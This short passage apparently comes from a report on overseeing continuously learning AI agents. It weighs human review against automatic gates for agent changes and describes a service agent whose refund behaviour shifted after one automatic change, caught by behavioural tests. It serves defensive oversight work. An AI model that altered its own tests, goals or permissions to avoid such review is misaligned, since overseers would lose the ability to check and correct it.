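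Each argument is strongest for a different kind of change, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A person should approve changes that are rare or hard to undo, and any change to the tests, the goals or the agent's permissions, since every automatic check depends on those. Shao and colleagues also recommend human review of any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety limits. Automatic gates are the only realistic option for frequent changes that are easy to reverse. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, and to keep track of the code that nobody reads.

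Reading a random sample of the automatic changes would help find recurring faults, but it would probably have missed the single refund that changed the service agent's behaviour. The ten test questions revealed that change within ten conversations. For an agent that learns continuously, regular tests of its behaviour may catch more than reading its changes one by one, provided the tests cover the affected behaviour, in this case refunds.
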